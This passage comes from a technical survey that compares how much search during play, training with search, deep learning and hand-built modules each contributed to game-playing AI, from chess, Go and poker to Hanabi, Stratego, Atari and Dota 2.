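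Using ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play to reach the same rating by a factor of about fifteen. Suppose a program needs 225 units of computation per move to reach that rating. With ten times the training computation it would need 15 units, and with a hundred times it would need one. The reduction stops once the search has shrunk to a single position.

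Jones had expected computation during play to be worth much less than computation in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He suggests that search during play only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network across all the positions that might come up. Training is done only once, so more training suits a program that will play many games, while a program that will play only a few can use less computation overall by training less and searching more.

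These figures make it harder to assign a fixed share of the credit to search during play, because a developer can choose how much of it to use. But they don't measure how much deep learning alone can replace search. Jones's training games searched 64 positions for every move, so his training compute already included a lot of search. He replaced search during play with a mixture of learning and earlier search.

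The exchange rate was also measured on a small board. The training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each increase in board size, so an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much as a 9×9 one if that trend continued. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the general pattern but not the figure of fifteen.

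### Chess without search during play

Another DeepMind team made the most ambitious attempt to replace chess search with a network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a large network could learn to approximate the results of Stockfish's search. They used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with up to 270 million parameters (adjustable weights).

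The team had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a given move. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chances.

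The team ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Each program was tested both with search and using only one of its network's outputs. The value-only versions look one move ahead, because they evaluate the position after each legal move.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 2,025 | 88.9% |
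| Transformer, 136 million | None | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | One move ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | One move ahead | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
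| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer came within 171 points of AlphaZero with search and solved almost as many puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But AlphaZero ran only 400 simulations, far fewer than in its match against Stockfish, and its network had 27.6 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the transformer. The result shows that a large network without search can nearly match a smaller one that does a modest search.

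Leela is a better example of what search still adds. Its value-only version was already stronger than the largest transformer, yet searching with 400 simulations raised its rating by another 440 points. The gain over the policy-only version was 566 points. For AlphaZero, the corresponding gains were 478 points over the value-only version and 693 over the policy-only version. How much search appears to contribute therefore depends on whether the value-only or policy-only version is used as the baseline.

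The best-known figure from this work is the network's Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three differences that may explain the gap. People resign lost games while programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They claim grandmaster strength only for games against people.

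The program also used Stockfish in some of its games. A network that sees only the current position may switch between plans when several moves are winning, and so fail to finish the game. If the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluations confirmed it, played the one that Stockfish rated highest. The program therefore used some search during play, though only in positions that were already overwhelmingly favourable.

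Search played a much larger part in training than in play. Every training label came from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, and more labels helped. In an ablation, 9-million-parameter networks that learned a value for every legal move solved 83.3% of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 65.7% for those that learned only Stockfish's preferred move. The first group had about 29 times as many labels, and a follow-up experiment with equal amounts of data suggested that this was the main reason for the difference.

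Ruoss and colleagues' results show that a network can play strong chess without searching when it chooses a move, because it can store a good approximation of what a search would find. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether a network could reach this level without learning from search. Even with 15.3 billion labels, the transformer remained 412 points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from.

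Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that ChessFormer, a newer searchless transformer from the Leela project, did better than their own model at a similar size and with less computation. Its developers adapted the design to chess, so some of the improvement came from human knowledge of the game.

### Adding a small network to Stockfish

Stockfish developed in the opposite direction, adding a small neural network to its existing alpha-beta search in 2020. The network's design, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", came from Yu Nasu's work on shogi programs in 2018. A move changes only a few pieces, so the program can adjust the totals in the network's first layer instead of recomputing them. This makes the network fast enough for an alpha-beta search that examines millions of positions a second.

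On the rating lists discussed earlier, the top ratings rose by only 18 to 125 points when Stockfish 12 introduced its network. Those gains include any other improvements made between the releases being compared. They are much smaller than the 1,200 points that AlphaGo Zero gained from better network design, but Stockfish's network replaced a formula that people had refined for years, and Go had no formula of similar quality.

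A small gain in rating could still decide which program was best. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) described the combination of alpha-beta search and a small network as the state of the art, able to beat Leela and run on an ordinary home computer. By 2022 both leading chess programs used deep learning, but the stronger one had a far smaller network than Leela and relied on it less.

Speed matters in chess as it did for AlphaGo's policy networks. Ruoss and colleagues describe their transformers as too slow for computer chess tournaments with limited computation, whereas NNUE trades some accuracy for speed because the search can correct many of its errors.

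Training also makes it hard to assign credit here. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish's network learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. Stockfish 16, which combined such a network with search, then supplied the labels for training the transformer. The "searchless" player therefore learned indirectly from hand-written rules, alpha-beta search and an earlier neural network. Switching off parts of the finished transformer could not show how much each of these contributed.

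### Networks that had not learned from search

A fairer test of deep learning without search would use a network that was also trained without it. AlphaGo's self-play policy network from 2016 comes close, and its rating without search was roughly 1,760 by the earlier estimate. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was rated 3,055, about 1,300 points higher, if the ratings from DeepMind's two tournaments are comparable. Search in training does not explain the whole difference, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and a different training procedure. The design alone added about 1,200 points when the networks played with search.

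Ruoss and colleagues' comparison also includes GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model trained on text, which reached a rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Its training did not use search to produce targets, but the text may have included games played by chess engines. The largest transformer, trained on Stockfish labels, was rated 544 points higher. The two networks differ in so many other ways that this gap doesn't measure the value of the labels.

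Hamrick and colleagues' experiment remains the cleanest of these comparisons because it changed the role of search while keeping the rest of MuZero's training largely the same. A similar test for full-board Go would train AlphaGo Zero's network through self-play with the same computing budget but no search, then compare it with the raw network rated 3,055. The difference in rating would measure how much search during training had strengthened the network. The 2,130 points AlphaGo Zero lost when DeepMind removed search measure only what search added during play.

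## Search with and without deep learning in poker, Hanabi and Stratego

The tree searches described so far rely on both players seeing the whole board, as they do in chess and Go. They don't work in poker, where each player holds cards that the others can't see. Researchers had to develop new methods for such games, and only some of these used deep learning. Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019) beat professionals at no-limit poker without any neural network, while DeepStack (2017) used networks to value positions.

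### Why ordinary tree search fails

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate a problem with search in games with hidden information. Player 1 chooses first, in secret, and then player 2 chooses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this game's equilibrium, both players choose Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability. If player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that player 2 plays this way, all three options have a value of 0, so always playing Rock looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices can always answer with Paper, which lowers the value of Rock to −1.

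In chess, a position has a fixed value under best play. In games with hidden information, its value also depends on how often the player would have made each move, because that determines what the opponent can infer. If a poker player bets only with strong hands, opponents learn to fold. A program must therefore choose probabilities for its actions and take into account what it would have done with other cards. Researchers measure a strategy by its *exploitability*, which is how much more it would lose against a worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would.

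### Learning from regret

Poker programs usually find these probabilities through *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a form of self-play. After each practice game, the program works out what every available action would have earned, and compares this with the average payoff of its current mix of actions. It keeps a running total for each action a:

R(a) = Σ [u(a) − ū]

u(a) is what action a would have earned in one practice game, and ū is the average payoff of the mix. R(a) is the *regret* for not having played action a more often. In the usual version, the program then plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret, treating negative totals as zero. The table shows an invented run of three practice games, with values in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors.

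| Game | Probabilities | Opponent plays | Payoffs | Average payoff | Total regrets afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | 1, −1, 0 | −1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | Paper | −1, 0, 1 | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

After the third game the regrets are equal, so the program returns to playing each option a third of the time. In a real run the regrets don't even out this neatly, because both players keep adjusting to each other. But in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the *average* of all the strategies played approaches a Nash equilibrium, though this isn't guaranteed with more players.

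CFR learns from experience, but it isn't deep learning because it stores its totals in a table instead of in a network's weights. The table is also its main limitation, since two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to store. Programs therefore solve a simplified game that treats similar bets and similar hands as identical, which gives them a *blueprint* strategy for the whole game. For Libratus, Brown and Sandholm grouped the 2.4 billion possible situations in the last betting round into 1.25 million (*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, 2018).

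### Re-solving part of the game during play

A blueprint this coarse plays the later rounds badly. *Re-solving* means computing a more detailed strategy for the rest of a hand once play gets there. This is the poker equivalent of search during play. However, the program can't treat the rest of the hand as a separate game, for the same reason that the search in rock-paper-scissors failed.

Suppose the opponent holds either a strong or a weak hand, and under the blueprint can expect to win 2 chips from this point with the strong hand and lose 1 with the weak hand. When Libratus re-solves, it gives an imagined opponent a choice between accepting that amount and playing on against the new strategy. If the new strategy folds to large bets too often, an opponent with the weak hand could bluff and win a chip instead of losing one. The imagined opponent would then play on, and the solver would have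 to correct the strategy. A strategy that leaves the opponent no better off with either hand is at least as good as the blueprint. Libratus uses estimates of these amounts, so this guarantee holds only up to the error in the estimates.

Earlier programs had skipped this step and assumed the opponent was following the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm compared the two approaches in three small poker games where they could calculate exploitability exactly, re-solving once at the start of the last betting round. Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a *big blind* (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per hand, or mbb.

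| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Re-solving that assumes the opponent follows the blueprint | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving with the opponent's choice | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Re-solving with the opponent's choice cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. The simpler method did better in one game, but in another it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. In another small game, the opponent could bet an amount that the simplified version didn't include. Rounding that bet to the nearest known size left an exploitability of 1,465 mbb, while computing a new response reduced it to 119 mbb. None of these gains came from neural networks.

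### Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus

The three programs deal differently with the problem that positions have no fixed values. Libratus plays its blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where the blueprint is detailed, and normally re-solves the rest of the hand from the third round on. A third module, which ran overnight between sessions, added responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

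DeepStack re-solves at every decision and has no blueprint for the whole game. Searching to the end of a hand would take too long, so it stops after a few actions and uses a neural network to value the positions it has reached. The network takes the pot size, the public cards and the probability of each hand that each player might hold, and returns a value for each of those hands. Because the inputs include the hand probabilities, the values can change with the players' strategies, as the rock-paper-scissors example requires. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, trained the two main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had first solved with CFR. Like AlphaZero's network, these networks learned to predict the results of an explicit calculation.

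Pluribus also stops its search early but uses no network. At the cutoff, it assumes that each player will choose among a few ready-made strategies for the rest of the hand. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who could choose among "always Rock", "always Paper" and "always Scissors" would beat a player who always chose Rock, so the search would have to mix its choices.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Winning margin (mbb per hand) | Hardware during play |
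|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 | One graphics card |
| Libratus | Four specialists in two-player poker, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | 1,400 processor cores |
| Pluribus | Five professionals at a six-player table | 10,000 | 48 | 28 processor cores |

Pluribus's margin comes from Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, and the core counts come from Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed Libratus. In two-player poker, professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb.

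DeepStack and Libratus faced different kinds of opponents, so DeepStack's margin, more than three times as large, is not directly comparable. DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, only the top three received prizes, and only 11 finished the 3,000 hands requested of them. Against those 11, the estimated margin was 394, and DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against ten of them. Libratus's four opponents were specialists who shared $120,000 according to how well they played, plus a guaranteed payment. Brown and Sandholm, who built the rival Libratus, also note that nobody had shown DeepStack beating earlier top programs. They had tested Libratus against such programs.

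Those tests amount to an ablation of Libratus. Its opponent was Baby Tartanian8, their own program, which had won the 2016 computer poker championship.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb per hand, with 95% margin of error) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with unlikely actions removed in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Re-solving, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
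| Re-solving as in the match against people | 63 ± 28 |

Re-solving improved the result by 71 mbb over the plain blueprint and by 45 over the edited one. The second gain is the fairer measure of what search added, because it is relative to the best version without search. If the margins of error are independent, that gain is uncertain by about 35 mbb either way. Matches between programs may also understate the benefit, since Baby Tartanian8 did not look for weaknesses in the blueprint as professionals would.

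Two years before Libratus, a program called Claudico lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand. Libratus won by 147, a rapid gain, though two matches against different teams are too few to establish a trend. Deep learning can't explain the gain, because Libratus had no neural networks. It came from CFR, re-solving and a large amount of computation. Carnegie Mellon University says developing Libratus's strategies took around 15 million core-hours.

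DeepStack's networks let it re-solve from the first round on a single graphics card, in under five seconds per decision. There were other ways to save computation. *Depth limited solving for imperfect information games* describes a program that let the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stopped. Running on a four-core processor, it beat two earlier top programs. Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy took 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

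Moravčík and colleagues also tested how easily an opponent could exploit DeepStack. A program that looks for weaknesses won at least 3,300 mbb per hand against each of three programs in the style of Libratus's blueprint, but lost to DeepStack. DeepStack uses both networks and re-solving, while the other three programs rely on stored strategies. Re-solving probably accounts for much of DeepStack's advantage, given how much it reduced exploitability on its own in Brown and Sandholm's small games.

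### Adding search to different Hanabi players

The poker programs differed in too many ways to show how much networks and search would each add to the same program. A better comparison comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to help one another play cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) added the same kinds of search to a hand-written player and to players trained with deep learning.

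In *single-agent search*, one player searches and the partner follows an agreed policy. The searching player lists the hands it might hold and rules out those that would have led the partner to act differently. For each legal action, it simulates the rest of the game many times from hands drawn from this list, with both players following the agreed policy. It then takes the action with the highest average score, unless the improvement over the policy's action is tiny.

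If both players did this independently, each would misread the other's moves, and Lerer and colleagues found that such pairs played badly. In *multi-agent search*, each player therefore also repeats the partner's search for every hand the partner might hold, if there are few enough possible hands. The table gives average scores in two-player games, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Policy | How people made it | No search | Single-agent search | Multi-agent search |
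|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| CloneBot | Network imitating SmartBot with single-agent search | 23.32 (40.6%) | 24.37 (64.6%) | – |
| DQN | Deep reinforcement learning | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD | Deep reinforcement learning, best earlier result | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

In Hanabi without search, SAD, the best deep-learning player, scores 1.09 points more than SmartBot, a hand-written player. Single-agent search adds 1.22 points to SmartBot, which puts it ahead of SAD without search. Multi-agent search adds 1.47 points to SmartBot but only 0.53 to SAD, which cuts SAD's lead to 0.15. It also cuts the DQN player's lead over SmartBot from 0.46 to 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

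The benefits of search and deep learning therefore overlap heavily. For SmartBot and SAD with multi-agent search, the interaction defined earlier is −0.94 points, compared with a total gain of 1.62. A Shapley calculation assigns 1.00 point of that gain to search and 0.62 to deep learning. The deep-learning share measures only SAD's advantage over SmartBot, one hand-written player.

The maximum score of 25 left SAD less room to improve, but this does not fully explain the overlap. Multi-agent search removed 73% of SmartBot's shortfall from 25 and 58% of SAD's, and it multiplied the odds of a perfect game by 4.4 for SmartBot and by 2.4 for SAD. Search therefore helped SmartBot, the hand-written player, more on both of these measures as well as in points gained.

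CloneBot, a network trained to imitate SmartBot with search, scored 0.33 points more than SmartBot alone, about a quarter of the 1.22 points that search had added. CloneBot with search scored higher than SmartBot with search.

In Hanabi with four or five players, the best starting policy for search was written by hand. It used hints as a numerical code and scored close to perfect, higher than any learned policy. Single-agent search improved it further and also raised the five-player score of SAD, a learned policy, from 23.01 to 23.91.

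*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes a different kind of search for Hanabi, in which players continue to train their network during the game with the same learning method that produced it. This search did much better than the earlier kind in a harder variant of Hanabi, where the starting policy was weaker. The gain is hard to credit to search alone, because this search works by adjusting the network's weights.

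### Noam Brown's case for search

Noam Brown worked on Libratus, Pluribus and the Hanabi study, and has argued for search more generally. In the Hanabi study, he and his co-authors wrote that search had been necessary for superhuman play in almost every benchmark game, and that it improves play dramatically compared with learning or hand-written rules alone. In a podcast interview with Imbue (2023), he contrasted the use of search in games with research on large language models, which at the time focused on larger models and more training while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed.

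The experiments support the claim that adding search helps a lot, but give less support for scaling it up. In Hanabi with SmartBot, single-agent search used about 150,000 simulated games for each real one and raised the score by 1.22 points. Lerer and colleagues then raised the number of simulated games about 1,200-fold by letting both players search more often, which added only another 0.27 points. The score was already close to the maximum, so extra search might help more in a game where programs have more room to improve.

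### Fog of War chess

Pieces in Fog of War chess move as in ordinary chess, but players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Poker's re-solving methods don't carry over easily because they have to account for every situation consistent with the information both players share. In two-player hold'em there are at most 1.6 million such situations, one for each combination of hands, but in Fog of War chess the number can reach 10^18.

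*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes how the program Obscuro makes the problem manageable. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and draws a few hundred at random. It builds a game tree from these and its earlier calculations, leaving out positions that can matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows the other knows. It then keeps computing an approximate equilibrium with a version of CFR and extending the tree until its time runs out.

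Obscuro beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. It evaluates new positions with Stockfish 14's neural network, which was trained for ordinary chess, yet Zhang and Sandholm present it as evidence of "the power of search alone" and stress that it runs on ordinary consumer hardware. Their ablation shows how much the network matters by replacing it with a simple formula that counts only pieces and visible squares. The table converts the results into Elo differences. The earlier program in the table is also theirs, from 2021.

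| Match | Score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| Obscuro against the earlier program | 85.1% | 303 |
| Obscuro against Obscuro with the simple formula | 81.9% | 262 |
| Obscuro with the simple formula against the earlier program | 55.0% | 35 |

Even with the crude formula and without a network, the better search beat the earlier program by 35 points. Replacing the formula with the network added another 262. By comparison, giving Obscuro 256 times as much time per move, from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds, added about 240 points. The first three doublings added about 45 points each, and the last three about 16 each.

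Even so, the 262 points probably overstate what deep learning contributed. Zhang and Sandholm say the simple formula would be unsuitable for ordinary chess. A fairer substitute would have been the hand-written formula that Stockfish used before 2020, which was much closer in strength to its replacement.

Four refinements to Obscuro's methods also show how the losses measured by removing components can mislead. Removing the refinements one at a time weakened Obscuro by 149, 56, 23 and 23 Elo points, a total of 251. The largest loss came from removing a rule that limits how randomly Obscuro chooses among its best moves. Yet removing all four together reduced its lead over the earlier program by only about 134 points, from 303 to 169. The refinements may depend on one another, or matches between similar versions of the program may exaggerate the differences.

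### Stratego with and without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind's researchers judged that existing search methods couldn't handle so many possibilities, so they built DeepNash without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how they combined self-play with a method designed to steer a network toward a Nash equilibrium. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the network has separate outputs for placing the pieces, selecting a piece, moving it and valuing the position.

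DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. Deep learning without search during play was therefore enough to reach expert level, though not to surpass the best people, in a game where the searches used in poker were impractical.

The program Ataraxos did surpass them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas the paper puts the cost of earlier industrial efforts in the millions.

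Ataraxos searches during play, but the search depends on neural networks at every step. A *belief network* generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. For each set of identities, another network plays out the candidate moves and evaluates the resulting positions. The program then adjusts its move probabilities for the current decision the same way it does during training.

The improvement over DeepNash can't all be credited to search, because the training changed too. In games like rock-paper-scissors, self-play tends to go in circles as each strategy is replaced by the one that beats it. Sokota and colleagues reduced this by starting with large updates and a strong pull toward less extreme strategies, then reducing both as training went on. They also wrote a much faster simulator. Separating the effects of search and training would require testing the trained network against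 strong opponents with search switched off. The same general design set new records in Hanabi with two to five players, so it works beyond Stratego, but this result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from search.

Superhuman play with hidden information may not always require search. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players build armies and capture territory on a map they can only partly see. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer through self-play for seven days on four graphics chips, with rewards based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. They highlight a better way to average the network's weights and a way to choose training examples that takes less computation, both of which are part of deep learning.

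## Hand-built modules in Atari, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy programs

DQN, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, like the Generals.io program, choose their actions during a game without search. People mostly added scripts, special interfaces, training bonuses and examples of human play to these programs. Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, has a planning module and filters for its messages. Testing some of these additions requires retraining the whole program, so the best comparisons come from Atari games, where training takes less computation.

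### DQN and what DeepMind told it about each game

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, which learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. It learned from the screen image and the score. Its neural network receives the last four screens, shrunk and converted to grayscale. For each joystick action, the network estimates the total future reward, counting later rewards slightly less. DQN usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random.

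After each action, training compares the network's estimate with a target:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the action and s′ is the new situation. The last term is the network's estimate for the best next action a′, multiplied by a discount γ, which was 0.99 in the later version. Suppose the network's estimate for an action was 5.5, the action earned 1 point, and the estimate for the best next action is 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so training raises the 5.5 estimate toward 5.95.

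A network that learns from its own estimates can become unstable, because raising one estimate often raises the next target too. DQN therefore stores its last million frames of experience and learns from random samples of them. The 2015 version also calculates its targets with an older copy of the network. Both techniques are part of the procedure that adjusts the weights, so they count as deep learning under the working definition.

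The 2013 program beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 49 games. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them. On 29 games it scored more than 75% of a professional games tester's result, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. The tester had practiced each game for about two hours. Researchers had only recently begun to use Atari games as a standard test, so there is no long trend from which to estimate how many years of progress the gain represents.

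DQN needed very little knowledge of any particular game. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but used the same design and settings for all of them. It gave the program the number of actions each game allowed, but not what they did. In games with several lives, DeepMind also treated each lost life as the end of a game during training, which may have taught the program to avoid dying.

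Mnih and colleagues ran ablations that disabled the store of experience, dropped the older copy of the network, or replaced the deep network with a single linear layer. Each change made the program play worse. Replacing the deep network is the most direct test of depth, but the linear layer is a weak substitute because it had to work from the same screen images. It might do much better with inputs that describe the screen more usefully.

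### Matching DQN with designed features

Liang, Machado and colleagues built such inputs in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Their program calculates the value of an action as a weighted sum of *features*, which are yes-or-no facts about the screen. Earlier linear programs had mostly used features tied to fixed positions, such as whether a certain region contains red. Liang and colleagues used relative positions, such as whether something yellow appears three tiles below something red, anywhere on the screen. With equal training, this feature set scored higher on average than all four older ones in 41 of 53 games.

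They then added two more ideas from DQN's design. One set of features also compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier to capture movement. The last set grouped neighboring pixels of the same color into "blobs", a crude way of recognizing objects. The table gives average scores over 24 training runs. In Pong, the score is the margin of victory, with a maximum of 21.

| Features | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Q*bert |
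|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | 10.9 | 7.1 | 505 | 3,648 |
| Relative positions and movement | 18.9 | 15.0 | 583 | 3,609 |
| Relative positions and movement of blobs | 20.1 | 46.7 | 723 | 6,947 |

The final version of the linear program has about 115 million possible features, although most never occur. Its comparison with DQN is imprecise because DeepMind had reported only one training run per game. If the two programs were equally good, the linear program's median run should beat DQN's single run in about half the games, and it did so in 21 of 49. The linear program passed 75% of the human score in 20 games with its median run and in 34 with its best run, compared with 29 for DQN.

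Liang and colleagues judged their linear program competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. DQN did far better in some games, such as Breakout and Star Gunner, while the linear program scored several times as much in others, such as Gravitar and Frostbite. DQN's scores may be too high, because DeepMind tested each network repeatedly during training and reported the best version. On an ordinary processor, the linear program made 56 to 300 decisions per second, compared with about five for DQN.

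These results suggest that much of DQN's advantage came from a few general properties of its network rather than from the features it learned for each game. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the features, because the linear program also used a different learning rule. The designed features don't count as hand-built modules here, because the same set was used for every game, but people still had to design them, while DQN learned its features through training.

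Liang and colleagues knew how DQN worked when they designed their features, so their results don't show that linear programs would have made the same gain without it. DQN gets credit for most of the gain if credit follows the order of invention, but deep learning gets much less if credit depends on how much of the gain would be lost by replacing it with the best later substitute.

### Teaching the same network by planning

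DQN also played Atari games less well than a much slower planner with no neural network. Guo, Singh and colleagues tested this planner in their 2014 paper *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*. It used a form of Monte Carlo tree search and usually simulated 10,000 possible continuations before each action, each up to 300 steps long. It ran these simulations in the emulator, the software that imitates the console, and had access to the game's hidden memory. It took seconds to choose an action, which was much too slow for real-time play.

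The researchers trained a network of DQN's 2013 design to choose the action the planner would choose, given the last four screens. In the version below, the planner first played 200 games. The partly trained network then played three more batches of 200, while the researchers recorded the action the planner would have chosen in each situation. This gave the network examples from situations that its own mistakes had led to. The last column shows how much of the gap between DQN and the planner the trained network closed.

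| Game | DQN | Planner | Network taught by the planner | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,233 | 5,388 | 41% |
| Breakout | 168 | 406 | 215 | 20% |
| Enduro | 470 | 788 | 601 | 41% |
| Pong | 20 | 21 | 19 | – |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,850 | 13,189 | 67% |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 3,257 | 2,701 | 64% |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 2,354 | 670 | 5% |

One network learned from a planner's search, while DQN learned from its own trial and error. The search-trained network beat DQN in every game except Pong, where both played almost perfectly. The two networks had the same design, so the improvement must have come from training. They also trained on different amounts of experience, so the gain doesn't reflect only the quality of the planner's output.

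The network could choose an action in about a ten-thousandth of a second and needed no access to the game's memory. Deep learning therefore turned a strong but impractical planner into a weaker player that worked in real time. The network also inherited the planner's weaknesses. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but this takes longer than the planner could look ahead, so neither the planner nor the network deliberately rescued them.

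Later Atari programs improved in both ways. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six extensions of DQN and set a new record without adding search. *Learning to Play* reports that a 2020 program succeeded in all 57 games of the usual test set, using a controller that adjusted how the program learned in each game. MuZero, by contrast, set its Atari records by combining learning with tree search.

### OpenAI Five's scripts, reward and restricted game

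OpenAI Five relied on more game-specific knowledge. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, or *hero*, who fights, collects gold and buys items. A game lasts about 45 minutes. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls it the first AI system to defeat world champions at an esport.

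The network made most decisions during a game, but people had supplied several other parts.

| Part | What people built or decided |
|---|---|
| Item and ability scripts | The order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities |
| Courier script | Control of the unit that carries items to heroes |
| Reserve script | Which items a hero kept in reserve |
| Hero selection | A program that looked ahead through the choices before the game |
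| Interface | About 16,000 values describing the game, in place of the screen image |
| Training reward | Bonuses for events such as collecting resources, as well as for winning |
| Restricted rules | 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and no items that let a player control several units at once |

Some of these scripts relied on the network. For example, human teams usually leave certain shared purchases to their poorest members, so one script used the network's forecast of how rich each hero would be at the end of the game to choose the buyer. This makes the boundary between hand-built and learned parts unclear, because people wrote the script's rule but the forecast came from training.

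Berner and colleagues believed that the program could eventually have played better without scripts for these decisions. This remains a guess, because the program reached superhuman strength before they tried to replace the scripts. They also explain that experiments were too expensive for them to test every detail, and that they made even some large design choices without full ablations.

The case for the training reward is stronger, because OpenAI's researchers found that the bonuses added to it were important for successful training. A win or loss comes only after about 20,000 actions, so it reveals little about which ones helped. People who knew the game chose the bonuses at the start of the project and made only minor changes later. The training program also subtracted the opposing team's reward from OpenAI Five's own, to reflect the competition between them.

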